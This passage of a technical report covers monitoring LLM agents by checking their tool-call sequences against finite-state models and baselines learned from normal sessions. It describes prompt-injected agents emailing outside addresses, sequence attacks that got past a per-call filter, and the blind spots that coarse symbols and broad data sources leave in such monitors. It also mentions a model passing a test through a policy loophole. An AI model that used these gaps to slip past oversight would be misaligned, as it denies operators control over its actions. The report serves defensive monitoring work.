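# Checking LLM agents' tool-call sequences against finite-state models of normal sessions

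## What the check compares, with a small example

A large language model (LLM) agent carries out a task by asking other software to do things such as look up a record, search documents or send a message. Each request is logged. One way to monitor the agent is to compare these logs with a finite-state model, which describes which requests may follow which. An engineer builds the model from sessions in which the agent worked normally, then checks whether new sessions fit it. The check uses the agent's actions and ignores the text it wrote, so in its basic form it doesn't need a second language model as a judge. Security researchers tried the idea on Unix programs in the 1990s, and business analysts developed a version for company workflows soon afterwards. It has only recently been applied to LLM agents, and most of the evidence for this use comes from preprints from 2025 and 2026.

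### Agents, tool calls and traces

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent runs. The language model first receives a system prompt, the standing instructions that fix its role, and then the user's request. It emits a tool call, with a tool name and a set of arguments in a declared format. The framework around the model passes the call to the right service and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or runs out of room for more text. Since the agent acts on the outside world through these calls, they are a natural place to watch it and to stop it.

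A session is one run of the agent on a task, from its first tool call to its last. A trace is the ordered record of that session's calls, a sequence (t₁, p₁), …, (tₖ, pₖ), where tᵢ is the name of the tool in the i-th call and pᵢ holds its arguments. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, uses "trace" more broadly, for the complete record of a run, including reasoning and messages. A finite-state model needs much less information. It replaces each call with a symbol, usually just the tool name, which reduces a session to a short string of labels.

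Consider an invented support agent with six tools, a somewhat larger relative of one that Dang uses as an illustration. Its operator has recorded 100 normal sessions, which follow three patterns:

- 60 sessions: `read_ticket`, `write_summary`, `send_email`, `close_ticket`
- 30 sessions: `read_ticket`, `search_kb`, `write_summary`, `send_email`, `close_ticket`
- 10 sessions: `read_customer_record`, `write_summary`, `close_ticket`

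`search_kb` searches the knowledge base, which holds the company's help articles. In the last ten sessions, the agent reads a customer's record, notes a summary and closes the ticket without writing to anyone.

### The finite-state model

A finite-state model consists of states and labelled transitions between them. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard notation (Q, A, δ, q₀, F). Q is a finite set of states, A is the set of symbols, q₀ is the start state, and F contains the states in which a trace may end. The transition function δ takes the current state and the next symbol and returns the next state. It is deterministic, so a trace can take at most one path. It is also partial, and for many pairs of state and symbol it returns nothing. The check depends on these gaps, because a model without them would let any call follow any other.

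A state sums up the session so far, and there is some choice in how much it should hold. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, mentions the task state, the agent's memory and the history of tool calls, along with facts such as "authenticated" that a checker can attach to a state. Cho and colleagues make the cheapest choice and keep only the last symbol. For the support agent this gives seven states, one for the start and one for each tool, and the 100 sessions contain the following transitions:

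| Current state | Calls that may follow (times seen) |
|---|---|
| start | `read_ticket` (90), `read_customer_record` (10) |
| `read_ticket` | `write_summary` (60), `search_kb` (30) |
| `search_kb` | `write_summary` (30) |
| `read_customer_record` | `write_summary` (10) |
| `write_summary` | `send_email` (90), `close_ticket` (10) |
| `send_email` | `close_ticket` (90) |
| `close_ticket` | none |

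Seven states and six symbols make 42 possible state-symbol pairs, nine of which occur in the recorded sessions. Models of real agents need not be much larger. Across twelve public datasets of agent runs, Cho and colleagues found alphabets of 6 to 42 symbols and obtained models of 7 to 43 states.

To check a trace, one starts at q₀ and applies δ to each symbol in turn. The final state is written δ*(q₀, a₁…aₖ), and it is defined only if every step is defined. If it is, the trace conforms to the model. A stricter check also requires the final state to belong to F. If F contains only `close_ticket`, a session that ends after `write_summary` deviates under this stricter check. Cho and colleagues include every state in F, so the same session would pass. Conformance can also be measured by degree, for instance by how far a trace gets before it reaches an undefined transition.

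Suppose a session begins with `read_ticket` and goes straight to `send_email`. The first call leads from the start to the state `read_ticket`. From there the table allows only `write_summary` and `search_kb`, so δ(`read_ticket`, `send_email`) has no value and the session deviates at its second call. In Dang's version of this case, an attacker has planted an instruction in material that the agent reads (indirect prompt injection), and the email goes to an outside address. A filter that examines each call on its own is unlikely to catch this, because the agent is allowed to send email, the address is well formed, and only the order of the calls is wrong. Dang reports that attacks built from individually acceptable calls got past Aegis, a filter of this kind, up to 75% of the time. That figure is the worst case rather than the average, and Dang developed a competing system.

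The sequence `read_customer_record`, `write_summary`, `send_email`, `close_ticket` conforms even though it occurs in none of the 100 sessions, because every step in it appears somewhere in the table. Once the agent has written a summary, the state no longer records whether the material came from a ticket or from a customer's file. An operator worried about private data would probably want to catch this session. Dang's states keep up to three earlier calls as well as the current one, which is enough to distinguish the two cases here.

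### Three uses of one comparison

Developers can use the comparison to grade test runs before an agent goes into service. *MANTRA* (2026), which generates compliance tests for tool-using agents, checks traces as well as final states because an agent can reach the right result by the wrong procedure. In a small demonstration in *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for verifying traces, an agent answers the same question about code twice and gives the same correct answer, but leaves two different traces. Such differences could matter in Anthropic's sample test for a refund, which requires a call that verifies the customer's identity, a refund of at most 100 and a confirmation. If the agent skipped the identity check, the refund would still go through and the ticket would still be resolved. However, Anthropic points out that checks written in code are brittle and fail valid runs that differ from the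 expected pattern.

With a live agent, the operator can let sessions run while a monitor compares the calls made so far and flags unusual sessions for a person to review. Cho and colleagues built such a monitor for SWE-agent, an agent that repairs software, with two rules about how much a run loops and how many distinct states it has visited. It flagged runs 32% of the way through on average, and 85.9% of the flagged runs went on to fail. However, 84.3% of all runs failed, so a monitor that flagged every run would have been right almost as often. The experiment also tested for task failure rather than misbehaviour.

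The third option is to block a call before it runs. In Dang's system, Praetor, a gateway sits between the agent and its tools and keeps a pointer to the current state of each session. When a call arrives, the gateway looks for a matching transition. If it finds one, it forwards the call and moves the pointer. Otherwise it blocks the call, returns an error message, logs the event and leaves the pointer where it was, so the agent can try something else. In Dang's tests, the check took 2.2 milliseconds per call, and blocking caused 2.0% of legitimate tasks to fail.

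In practice, these uses differ in what happens when the check is wrong. A wrong verdict in a test wastes some of an engineer's time and distorts a score, a wrong flag wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, and a wrong block leaves a customer without an answer. A model that is good enough for flagging may therefore be too crude for blocking, even though the comparison is the same.

### Where the method comes from

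A system call is a request from a running program to the operating system, for example to open a file, and is roughly analogous to an agent's tool call. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) described a program's normal behaviour by recording which system calls follow which within a short window. Their worked example has a normal run of eight calls: `open`, `read`, `mmap`, `mmap`, `open`, `getrlimit`, `mmap`, `close`. If `open` replaces the fourth call and the window looks three calls ahead, the altered run produces 4 mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22%.

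In the main experiment, the researchers put 112 artificial messages through sendmail, a mail program, to cover as many normal variations as they could think of. The messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but, with a window of six, only about 1,500 entries in the record of normal behaviour. The researchers then traced several successful attacks on sendmail and on the print program lpr, and found that between 0.3% and 4.2% of the sequences were abnormal at that window length. Such small percentages are usable only if normal runs produce almost no abnormal sequences. The normal runs here met that condition, but they used prepared messages rather than everyday mail, and the paper calls its results preliminary.

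Forrest and colleagues stated two conditions for their method to work. A program's calls must be locally consistent, which they expected because the code is fixed and makes its calls at fixed places. An attack must also cause the program to make some unusual short sequence of calls. They expected to miss an intruder who logs in with somebody else's account, because that intruder may never cause such a sequence.

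Three years later Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, in *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*, asked whether a better model would help. They compared a plain list of observed sequences, a list that also treated rare sequences as suspicious, a set of learned rules, and a hidden Markov model, which is a finite-state model with probabilities and states that nobody observes directly. The hidden Markov model had the best accuracy on average, but it took about two months to train on the largest dataset, while the other methods took a few hours. At the thresholds chosen for comparison, the plain list and the hidden Markov model had the same average detection rate, 96.9%. False alarms varied more between programs than between methods. Warrender and colleagues concluded that the choice of what to record matters more than the choice of model. Their conclusion is worth taking seriously, although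 they did not estimate the error in these figures and called the comparison suggestive.

The word "conformance" comes from process mining, the study of business processes through event logs. Each log entry names a case, an activity and a time. For an agent, the case is the session and the activity is the symbol. Conformance checking compares the log with a model of the process, which may require, for example, two checks on any purchase order above one million euros. If the model describes how people work, a mismatch shows that the description is incomplete, but if the model is a rule, a mismatch means somebody has broken it, possibly for a good reason. An agent's operator learns the baseline as a description and then enforces it as a rule, which is enough to cause some false alarms.

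Work on checking agents draws openly on process mining. *AgentLTL* describes its method as conformance checking adapted to agents, and Cho and colleagues describe their model as a deterministic version of the directly-follows graph, the field's standard diagram of which activities directly follow which.

### What changes when the program is an agent

Programs and agents have vocabularies of similar size. Most of the programs that Warrender and colleagues tested used about 40 different system calls, which is near the top of the range for agents. Short-range order also helps predict an agent's next symbol. In Cho and colleagues' data, knowing the previous symbol removes 51–68% of the uncertainty (measured as entropy) about the next one.

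A Unix program repeats itself because its code is fixed, whereas an agent's language model picks each call afresh. Cho and colleagues suggest that the tools, tasks and prompts keep the agent's calls regular instead. They built a single finite-state model from runs of four LLMs on a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and it could follow the calls of each LLM with a score of 1.000. That score is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four LLMs contributed runs to the model. Better evidence comes from the models built separately for each LLM, which shared a backbone of transitions that the paper puts at 80–92%.

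Arguments are a bigger problem. Forrest and colleagues deliberately left them out to see how well order alone would work. With an agent, an email to the customer and an email to a stranger have the same symbol and take the same transition, so the table above can't distinguish them. Dang therefore adds an argument guard to each transition, which limits the values it accepts. The transition function then takes the whole call (t, p) and returns a state only if the step exists and the arguments pass the guard.

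An agent can also do the same task correctly in several orders. The support agent may search again if its first search finds nothing, but the table has no entry for `search_kb` after `search_kb`, even though the repeated search is harmless. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide for developers of coding agents, advises against enforcing a rigid tool sequence on complex tasks, where the model may take an unexpected but correct path. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed as written because it found a loophole in the booking policy, which gave the user a better result than the test's designers had planned for.

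Dang restricts the method to agents with one role and a small, stable set of tools, and expects larger finite-state models and more blocked work elsewhere. Cho and colleagues' results are more encouraging, since 25 states were enough to follow nearly all the calls in unseen runs of SWE-agent. But those runs all came from one agent on one kind of task, so they are limited evidence about an agent whose tasks change daily.

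## Recording sessions and turning calls into symbols

The support agent's table came from 100 sessions, each already a short list of tool names. Real logs take some work to get into that form. A log may spread one job over several records, mix the calls of two agents, or omit the version of the prompt. These faults cause the finite-state model to include transitions that the agent never makes or omit transitions that it normally makes.

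### What to log

Tool names in the right order are enough to draw the model, but the operator needs other fields to put each call in the right session, interpret repeated calls, and know later which agent produced the baseline. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the records software emits about its own operation, includes names for most of these fields. Its basic record is the span, which describes one operation with a start and an end. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines an `invoke_agent` span for an agent run and mentions an `execute_tool` span for a tool call.

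| Field | Use in the monitor | OpenTelemetry attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Session identifier | groups calls into a trace | `gen_ai.conversation.id` (may cover several sessions) |
| Tool name | becomes the symbol | `gen_ai.tool.name` |
| Arguments | argument guards, finer symbols | part of the optional message content |
| Result status | explains repeated calls | `error.type` |
| Time | orders calls, shows overlaps | start and end of the span |
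| Data source | data-source set | `gen_ai.data_source.id` |
| Agent and model version | shows which baseline applies | `gen_ai.agent.version`, `gen_ai.response.model` |
| Prompt version | shows which baseline applies | none listed for agent runs |
| Acting user | separates users with different rights | none listed for agent runs |

Some agents record part of the session data without extra code. According to Honeycomb, a monitoring vendor, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code sets the conversation identifier, model and tool name.

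Operators need to decide whether to record tool-call arguments, because OpenTelemetry makes message content opt-in and warns that it is likely to include personal data. With default settings, a recording may therefore show which tools ran but not their arguments. That is enough to check the order of calls, but not to evaluate argument guards. As a compromise, operators can store derived values instead of the raw text, such as the domain of an email's recipient or the top folder of a file path.

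It is easy to forget to record model and prompt versions. OpenTelemetry distinguishes the model that an agent requested (`gpt-4`, in its example) from the model that answered (`gpt-4-0613`). The answering model is the one to record, because a provider can point a general name at a new model without any change on the operator's side. For the prompt, the operator can add a custom field with a fingerprint of the text. In *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) published records of 635,886 sessions in which coding agents worked on public GitHub repositories, but 25.3% of those sessions have no record of the model and so can't be sorted by it.

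The OpenTelemetry names may still change. OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* sends readers to a separate repository for its generative AI conventions. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and says that on August 21 the conventions were still marked "Development", with no official release from the new repository. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. For instance, version 1.37 renamed the model provider field, and version 1.41 split the `invoke_agent` span into two forms. OpenTelemetry also tells older software to keep using its old version of the conventions by default, so two agents in one company can log the same event under different names. It's sensible to translate everything into fixed internal names before building a model, because otherwise an update to the logging software can look like a change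 in the agent.

### In the framework or at a gateway

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) detects anomalies using data from a gateway like the one in Dang's Praetor, because an operator often can't see an agent's prompts or internal reasoning, for example when these are confidential. In the paper's example, a clinic's triage agent reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The gateway logs each tool's input and output and the relative order of the calls, and the detector needs only this log.

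Logging in the agent framework captures more context than logging at a gateway, including the prompt version, the user's identity, and whether the language model requested a repeated call or the software resent it. But a faulty or compromised agent may leave calls out of its own log. A gateway doesn't rely on the agent to report its calls, but it misses anything that doesn't pass through it, such as a file edit inside the agent's own process. It also can't assign calls to sessions unless the agent passes along an identifier. Where both options are available, an operator can record at both points, compare the logs, and investigate calls that appear only at the gateway.

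Framework logs can record the same tool call twice, once as a request and once as an execution. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each call to the language model, which may return a tool request, in addition to the span for the tool's execution. A baseline of completed work should count only executions.

### Where a session begins and ends

Other studies often use "session" for a whole conversation, in which the user may make many requests. Richards and colleagues use it for one execution of the agent, as this report does, and call the larger unit a task. On GitHub's platform, a developer assigns a task, the agent runs in a fresh sandbox, and each later request on the same task starts another session. The dataset has 363,624 tasks, with about 1.75 sessions per task. Its 28,487,431 tool calls average 45.6 per session with a non-empty log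 and about 78 per task, so switching units would greatly change a baseline for session length.

OpenTelemetry's conversation identifier corresponds to the larger unit, so an agent that talks to users needs a separate identifier for each run. A practical rule is to open a session when a request arrives, close it at the final answer, an error or a time limit, and record which of these ended it. Follow-up sessions need a label too. Richards and colleagues show a task in which the agent responds to a review comment in one session and then resolves a merge conflict in a second. Because the second session starts mid-job, a model trained only on opening sessions might flag its first call.

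It also helps to log what started each session. Between November 24 and December 8, 2025, GitHub's platform logged 54,299 agent sessions, of which 35,080 were requests for code review, a type that is rare in the rest of the data. Richards and colleagues suspect that GitHub briefly recorded reviews as agent sessions. A baseline built from those two weeks would have described mostly reviews. If the log includes the trigger, an operator can filter out the reviews in one step.

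### Retries, parallel calls and sub-agents

Frameworks often resend a request after a timeout without consulting the language model. These retries don't reflect the agent's choices, so the log should record the request and its retries as one call. If the language model issues the call again after receiving an error message, the trace should include the repeat. At a gateway, both cases appear as two identical requests a few seconds apart unless the framework adds an attempt number.

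Including a tool call's result in its symbol can help. If a successful `send_email` and a failed one have separate symbols, the finite-state model can allow a second email after a failure and reject it after a success. This adds one symbol for each tool whose results are separated. Honeycomb advises developers to copy a failed tool call's error status to the parent span, so errors should be counted only on tool spans to avoid counting the same failure twice.

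Language models can also request several calls in one step, and a single log entry in AgentLogs may hold several. If the log lists them by completion time, their order depends on network speed. The simplest fix is to sort calls from the same step, for example alphabetically. Liu and colleagues deal with a related case, in which the calls come one after another but their order doesn't matter. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, the triage agent may consult orthopaedics before psychiatry or the other way round. Their method looks for both orders in past traces and can then treat the two tools as interchangeable. Sorting all the calls in a session would also erase orders that matter, such as reading a ticket before sending an email.

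Sub-agents, to which a main agent hands parts of its work, make the mixing worse. Two sub-agents making three calls each at the same time can produce 20 different merged sequences, and no agent chose the order of any of them. It's usually better to give each sub-agent its own trace and finite-state model, and to show it as one symbol in the main agent's trace. This requires an identifier for the sub-agent and a link to its parent. Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, a proposal from developers of the web publishing system, describes parent and sub-agent calls that share an identifier in a custom tag, which every dashboard needs its own code to decode. The proposal would use OpenTelemetry's standard conversation identifier instead. That would keep related calls together, but separating the agents would still require the parent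 link.

### From call to symbol

Once the calls are in order, a fixed rule turns each one into a symbol. Cho and colleagues apply three rules in order of priority. If a message contains a tool call, the function name becomes the symbol. Otherwise they look for an action tag, such as the CLICK or TYPE attached to each step in some web-navigation data. For agents that write commands in code blocks, they use the command word. A message that fits none of these rules is labeled with its role and content type, for example `user:text`.

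The last rule means that user messages and tool results become symbols too. In the SWE-agent data, replies from the environment arrive as user messages. The symbol `user:text` makes up 49.9% of all state visits and never follows itself, so it must fill nearly every second position. This alternation alone reduces uncertainty about the next symbol by about one bit. Cho and colleagues measured a 51% drop in uncertainty, from 2.16 bits to 1.06, once the previous symbol is known, and alternation accounts for almost all of it. Looking back one symbol further, to the agent's previous action, lowers the uncertainty to 0.80 bits, a further reduction of about a quarter. An operator who records only tool calls should expect knowledge of their order to reduce uncertainty by closer to a quarter than 51%, at least for an agent like this one.

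Including tool results in the trace also weakens a model whose state is only the last symbol. The support agent would reach the same state, `tool:text`, after `read_ticket` and after `write_summary`. The model would then accept any call that had ever followed any result, including the email sent straight after reading a ticket. For this kind of model, it is better to leave results out or reduce them to a success or failure mark on the call.

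Cho and colleagues also tested coarser and finer labels. The coarsest labels record only the role behind a message, such as user or assistant. The three more detailed schemes gave the same results as one another on both datasets reported in full, so only the comparison with roles is informative. On SWE-agent, roles give 2 symbols and the detailed labels give 18. Replay fitness, the share of a trace's calls that the model can follow before it meets a missing transition, was 1.000 with 2 symbols and 0.999 with 18. The AUROC for predicting task failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.663 with roles and 0.659 with the detailed labels. The default labels did at least as well as roles on ten of twelve datasets. They scored 0.05 to 0.20 higher on four datasets where roles gave three symbols or fewer.

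The paper takes this as evidence that the method is robust to the choice of labels, but it is weak evidence for a monitor meant to detect misbehaviour. A model with two alternating symbols fits almost every trace because it allows every tool in every order, and replay fitness doesn't penalise that. The prediction scores, like those of the SWE-agent monitor, are for task failure rather than misbehaviour. It therefore makes more sense to choose labels based on which calls the operator needs to distinguish.

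### The trouble with a shell tool

A shell tool runs whatever command the agent types. If every command gets the symbol `bash`, listing a folder, running tests and uploading a customer file all produce the same symbol. The finite-state model soon learns that `bash` may follow `bash`, and then accepts any series of commands.

Shell interaction accounts for 37.4% of tool calls in AgentLogs, about 17 in an average session, close behind file operations at 39.9%. Nearly all these sessions come from one product, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, so the share may differ for other coding agents. A similar problem appears in Mind2Web, one of Cho and colleagues' web-navigation datasets, where clicks make up 72% of state visits regardless of what the agent clicks on. Always guessing the most common symbol predicted the next one correctly 80.2% of the time, the same as the finite-state model, so modeling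 the order of symbols did not improve these predictions.

The remedy is to derive the symbol from the command. SWE-agent's runs contained 175 different commands, which Cho and colleagues grouped by function (search, navigate, edit, execute and submit, with separate categories for user and assistant messages). Without grouping, there would be 30,625 possible ordered pairs, far too many to learn from a few thousand sessions. "Execute" is still a broad label, though, and a security monitor would probably need groups based on effects, such as reading a local file, deleting one or contacting an outside address.

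A line such as `cd src && pytest` contains two commands, so a rule that uses only the first word as the symbol would record just the change of folder. The mapping should split such lines and give each command its own symbol. A line that runs a script, such as `python fix.py`, shows almost nothing about what the script does. For those calls, the operator needs other records, such as logs of the sandbox's network connections.

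### How many sessions to record

The number of sessions needed depends mainly on how rare the transitions are that the model should contain. Suppose the agent's normal behaviour has r transitions and each appears in a session with probability at least p. The chance that N independent sessions all lack a particular transition is at most (1 − p)ᴺ, which is no more than e^(−Np). The chance of missing at least one of the r transitions is then at most r·e^(−Np). Setting this no higher than an accepted risk d gives the bound in Cho and colleagues' paper:

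N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/d)

The SWE-agent model has 51 transitions (r = 51). If each occurs in at least 1% of sessions (p = 1%) and the operator accepts a 5% chance of missing at least one, then the number of recorded sessions must satisfy N ≥ 100 × ln(1,020), or about 693. Doubling the number of transitions adds only about 70 sessions, whereas halving p doubles the requirement. Finer symbols require more sessions mainly because they make each transition rarer. If an operator splits every transition into five equally common ones, r rises to 255, p falls to 0.2%, and the bound rises to about 4,270 sessions.

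The calculation assumes that sessions are independent and come from the same mix of tasks. Fifty sessions from one batch of similar tickets give the operator less information than fifty unrelated ones. Cho and colleagues found that dependence in their data raised the requirement by about 11% on average, which would mean roughly 770 sessions here. The bound also assumes that seeing a transition once is enough, but Cho and colleagues' construction usually deletes transitions seen only once. Requiring each transition to occur in two different sessions raises the requirement from 693 sessions to about 925.

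The operator has to choose p, because nobody can measure the frequency of a transition that hasn't yet appeared. Choosing 1% leaves out anything rarer, and a transition that occurs in one session out of a thousand has a 50% chance of being absent from 693 sessions. In the SWE-agent data, replay fitness reached 0.99 after 240 runs, but new commands kept appearing until about run 1,200. If the operator stops recording when average fitness levels off, many of those late commands will cause false alarms, although a longer recording is also more likely to include an attack.

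## Baselines for call counts, session shapes and data sources

A finite-state model that tracks only the last call can't count how many calls came before it. If the support agent's operator decides that repeated searches are harmless and adds a transition from `search_kb` back to itself, the model will accept any number of searches in a row, whether two or two thousand. A limit on the number of calls prevents this. The operator can use the same logs to build two more baselines that ignore the exact order of calls: one describes the overall shape of a session, and the other lists the data that the agent reads and writes.

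### Call counts

The basic counts are the number of calls in a session and the number of calls to each tool. Of the support agent's 100 sessions, 60 have four calls, 30 have five and 10 have three. The mean is 4.2 and the standard deviation is 0.6. A common rule flags any session more than three standard deviations from the mean, which is fewer than 2.4 calls or more than 6.0. Those limits are reasonable because the counts are close together.

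The rule works badly when most sessions are short and a few are very long. Suppose a coding agent's sessions have a median of 30 calls and follow a log-normal distribution, in which the natural logarithms of the counts form a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is then about 49 calls and the standard deviation about 65, so the limits are −145 and 244. No session has fewer than zero calls, so the rule can never flag one for being too short. The upper limit falsely flags 1.8% of normal sessions, about 13 times the 0.13% expected if the counts themselves followed a bell curve. Extreme sessions in the recordings also distort the limits. Adding one runaway session of 5,000 calls to 1,000 normal ones would raise the standard deviation to 169 and the upper limit to 562.

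Quantiles work better for such counts. The operator sorts the recorded counts and picks the values that cut off a chosen share at each end. For this coding agent, the 1st and 99th percentiles are about 3 and 307 calls, so 1% of normal sessions fall outside each limit. The runaway session moves the upper limit by at most one place in the sorted list, no matter how long the session is.

Estimating extreme quantiles of session length requires many recorded sessions. With 100 sessions, the estimated 99th percentile depends on the one or two longest. The operator needs 299 sessions to be 95% confident that the longest reaches the true 99th percentile, because the probability that all N sessions fall short of it, 0.99ᴺ, must be below 0.05.

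Counts per tool contain many zeros. The support agent calls `read_customer_record` once in each of 10 sessions and never in the other 90, so an average of 0.1 calls describes none of them. A clearer baseline records the share of sessions that use the tool and the number of calls in those sessions. Each additional limit also produces its own false alarms. If 20 tools each have a limit at the 99th percentile, up to 20% of normal sessions could exceed at least one.

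It's therefore better to choose a few counts that relate to possible harm. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, suggests counting outbound emails and retrievals across customers for a support agent, commits and commands for a coding agent, and queries and cross-table joins for a data-analysis agent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, also recommends tracking cost and watching for spikes in destructive operations. Some of these counts should run across sessions. An agent that sends one email in each of 500 sessions would stay within a per-session limit, but an hourly count would show the surge.

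### How much normal counts vary

Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 252,557 sessions over six weeks for *TraceDance*, a system that builds tests from records of deployed agents. Of these, 75,076 came from Claude Code and 177,481 from OpenClaw, an agent people use mainly for communication, scheduling and automation.

| Average per session | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 52.4 | 22.2 |
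| Agent turns | 23.7 | 13.4 |
| Inputs written by users | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Inputs generated by the agent's software | 2.0 | 7.4 |

A single baseline for both agents would have a mean of about 31 calls, which is typical of neither. Most of the sessions used models from one family, Doubao Seed 2.0, so the difference between the agents probably comes largely from the tasks and the software around the model.

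A session in this dataset can contain several requests, so Claude Code's 52.4 calls per session aren't directly comparable with the 45.6 per run in AgentLogs. Per input, Claude Code averages about 6.7 calls and OpenClaw about 2.1, a ratio of 3.2, compared with 2.4 per session. These averages show that normal call counts differ between deployments, but Min and colleagues report no measure of spread, so the averages can't be used to set limits for a new deployment.

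### Session shape

Two sessions of equal length can look quite different, and a handful of features captures much of the difference.

| Feature | Support agent's normal sessions | Change it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Opening call | `read_ticket` (90), `read_customer_record` (10) | work that starts without the usual request |
| Closing call | `close_ticket` (100) | an unfinished job, or an extra action at the end |
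| Distinct tools | 3 to 5 | use of tools that the task doesn't need |
| Most calls to one tool | 1 | bulk reading or sending |
| Repeated blocks of calls | none | an agent stuck in a loop |
| Gaps between calls | not recorded in the example | scripted bursts, or a different person in control |

One measure of repetition is the share of calls whose symbol has already appeared in the session. A 20-call session that uses four tools scores 16 out of 20, or 80%. This share tends to rise with length because an agent has a limited number of tools, so operators should compare sessions of similar length.

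To find loops, the monitor searches for a block of symbols that occurs several times in a row, such as edit, test, edit, test. This pattern is normal for a coding agent, but the arguments and results help to distinguish progress from a stall. If the edits change and fewer tests fail each time, the agent is making progress, while repeating the same call with the same arguments and the same error suggests that it is stuck. Min and colleagues build tests for 28 kinds of undesirable behaviour, including unchanged retries after a failure.

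Timing is less dependable than the other features. The gap between two calls includes the time the language model takes to write the next one, so a busy provider can slow every session at once. Activity at night can also be normal. Software generated 69% of the inputs in the OpenClaw sessions, including scheduled prompts that wake the agent without a user. Timing limits should therefore be wide and set separately for scheduled and user-started sessions.

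### Data sources and the chance of a new one

The data-source set lists the databases, files, sites and services that the agent reads or writes in normal sessions. In the simplest check, the monitor flags any access outside the set. The operator then needs to know how often a normal session will touch something new, and the Good–Turing estimate gives an approximate answer:

P(next access is to a new source) ≈ n₁/N

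Here N is the number of recorded accesses and n₁ is the number of sources that appear exactly once. To see why this works, suppose we remove one access at random. Its source is missing from the remaining record only if it appeared once, which is true of n₁ of the N accesses. The next real access relates to the full record in nearly the same way as the removed access relates to the remaining record.

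If 6 sources appear exactly once in 1,000 accesses, the next access has about a 0.6% chance of using a new source. For a session with 10 accesses, the chance of at least one new source is 1 − 0.994¹⁰, or about 6%. An operator with 200 such sessions a day would get about 12 flags a day even when nothing is wrong. This estimate is rough because 6 is a small count. It could easily have been 3 or 10, which would give session rates of about 3% or 10%.

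The calculation also treats accesses as independent, but an agent that opens a new file may well read it several times. That file then no longer counts as a source seen once, so n₁ is too low. Counting the number of sessions in which each source appears, instead of the number of accesses, fixes this. Suppose the 1,000 accesses came from 100 sessions, and nine sources each appeared in only one session, including three that were accessed several times in that session. The next session should then touch about 9/100 = 0.09 new sources on average, so at most about 9% of sessions would raise a flag.

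The estimate can also help the operator decide how finely to define a source. If every ticket or customer record counts as a separate source, nearly every session touches a new one and the check is useless. The database table, top-level folder or website domain is usually a better unit. If n₁/N stays high even at that level, as it may for an agent that browses the web, alerts for unknown sources won't be useful.

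Broad units can also hide improper access. If the source is the whole customer table, the support agent can read customer B's record while working on customer A's ticket without leaving the set. To catch this, the operator needs a set for each task or user. agentnorm, a small open-source package, labels every session with the customer it serves and lets the developer write a function that finds which customer's data a call touched. If the function can't identify the customer, the package treats the access as permitted, because the package's developers consider a false alarm worse than a miss. An operator with very sensitive data might prefer to flag these calls.

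### Read and write access

Separate sets for reading and writing are useful because an agent that normally reads a database may have no reason to change it. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tested how much this distinction matters. In Shavit's system, a language model uses the user's request to write a plan of the tools the task should need, and ordinary code checks each call against the plan. The test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, some with indirect prompt injections.

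Shavit sorted AgentDojo's 69 tools by hand into 44 that only read the user's own data, 24 that write or act on the outside world, and one, `get_webpage`, that reads from outside. He put `get_webpage` in its own class because a web address can carry data out. Exempting the 44 local reads from the check lowered the share of legitimate calls flagged from 25.0% to 13.9%, while attack success at the harmful step stayed at 2.0%. Exempting `get_webpage` as well raised attack success to 5.8%.

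These figures come from replayed logs of an older model, gpt-4o, and from a plan rather than a learned baseline, but the reasoning still applies. A new read of the user's own data may deserve only a note in the log, whereas a new write or outside address deserves a closer look. Shavit points out the exception, an attack that leaks data through reads alone.

### Which sessions to compare

AWS warns that generic thresholds cause false alarms or missed detections because different types of agent have different normal patterns. According to its documentation, *Detecting anomalies*, Boomi's commercial monitoring product computes normal ranges for each agent from its last 30 days of activity and evaluates each running instance separately. Even one agent may need several baselines, since a new model or prompt can change how many calls it makes, different tasks require different tools, and users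 have different permissions and habits.

For the support agent, a separate baseline for each task family could flag a session that passes the other checks. The finite-state model accepts the unrecorded session that reads a customer's record and then sends an email, and the session's counts of four calls and one email are also normal. But suppose the ten recorded sessions that begin with `read_customer_record` are all file updates, a separate task from answering tickets. None of the ten contains an email, so an email limit for that family would flag the new session. Ten sessions are weak evidence, however, because even if 26% of legitimate file updates included an email, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in ten.

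The monitor should take the task family from whatever started the session, such as a scheduled job or a particular type of ticket. If it inferred the family from the calls, it could assign an agent that had strayed from its task to a family where the new behaviour is normal.

Splitting the data by agent version, task family and user soon leaves too little in each group. Three versions, five task families and 40 users make 600 groups, and at 299 sessions per group, the limit on session length alone would require about 180,000 sessions. A sensible compromise is to keep baselines for call counts and session shapes by version and task family, and to use per-user baselines only for data sources, where access rights differ. A new user can start with the task family's baseline. If the operator sets a length limit from one user's 24 oldest recorded sessions, the next normal session has about a 4%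 chance (1 in 25) of being longer than all of them.

### A test with simulated users

Shavit also tested whether a baseline for each user can reveal that somebody else has taken over, or that behaviour has changed. AgentDojo's runs contain only three to five calls, so he joined 20 to 30 of them into each session, which gave about 51 calls. He created 12 simulated users, each with a personal mix of email, calendar, file and other tasks and a personal speed. Every user had 24 normal sessions for training, 8 for validation and 20 for testing, plus 20 test sessions for each of three changes:

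- **Splice:** partway through the session, the tasks start to come from the user with the most different mix.
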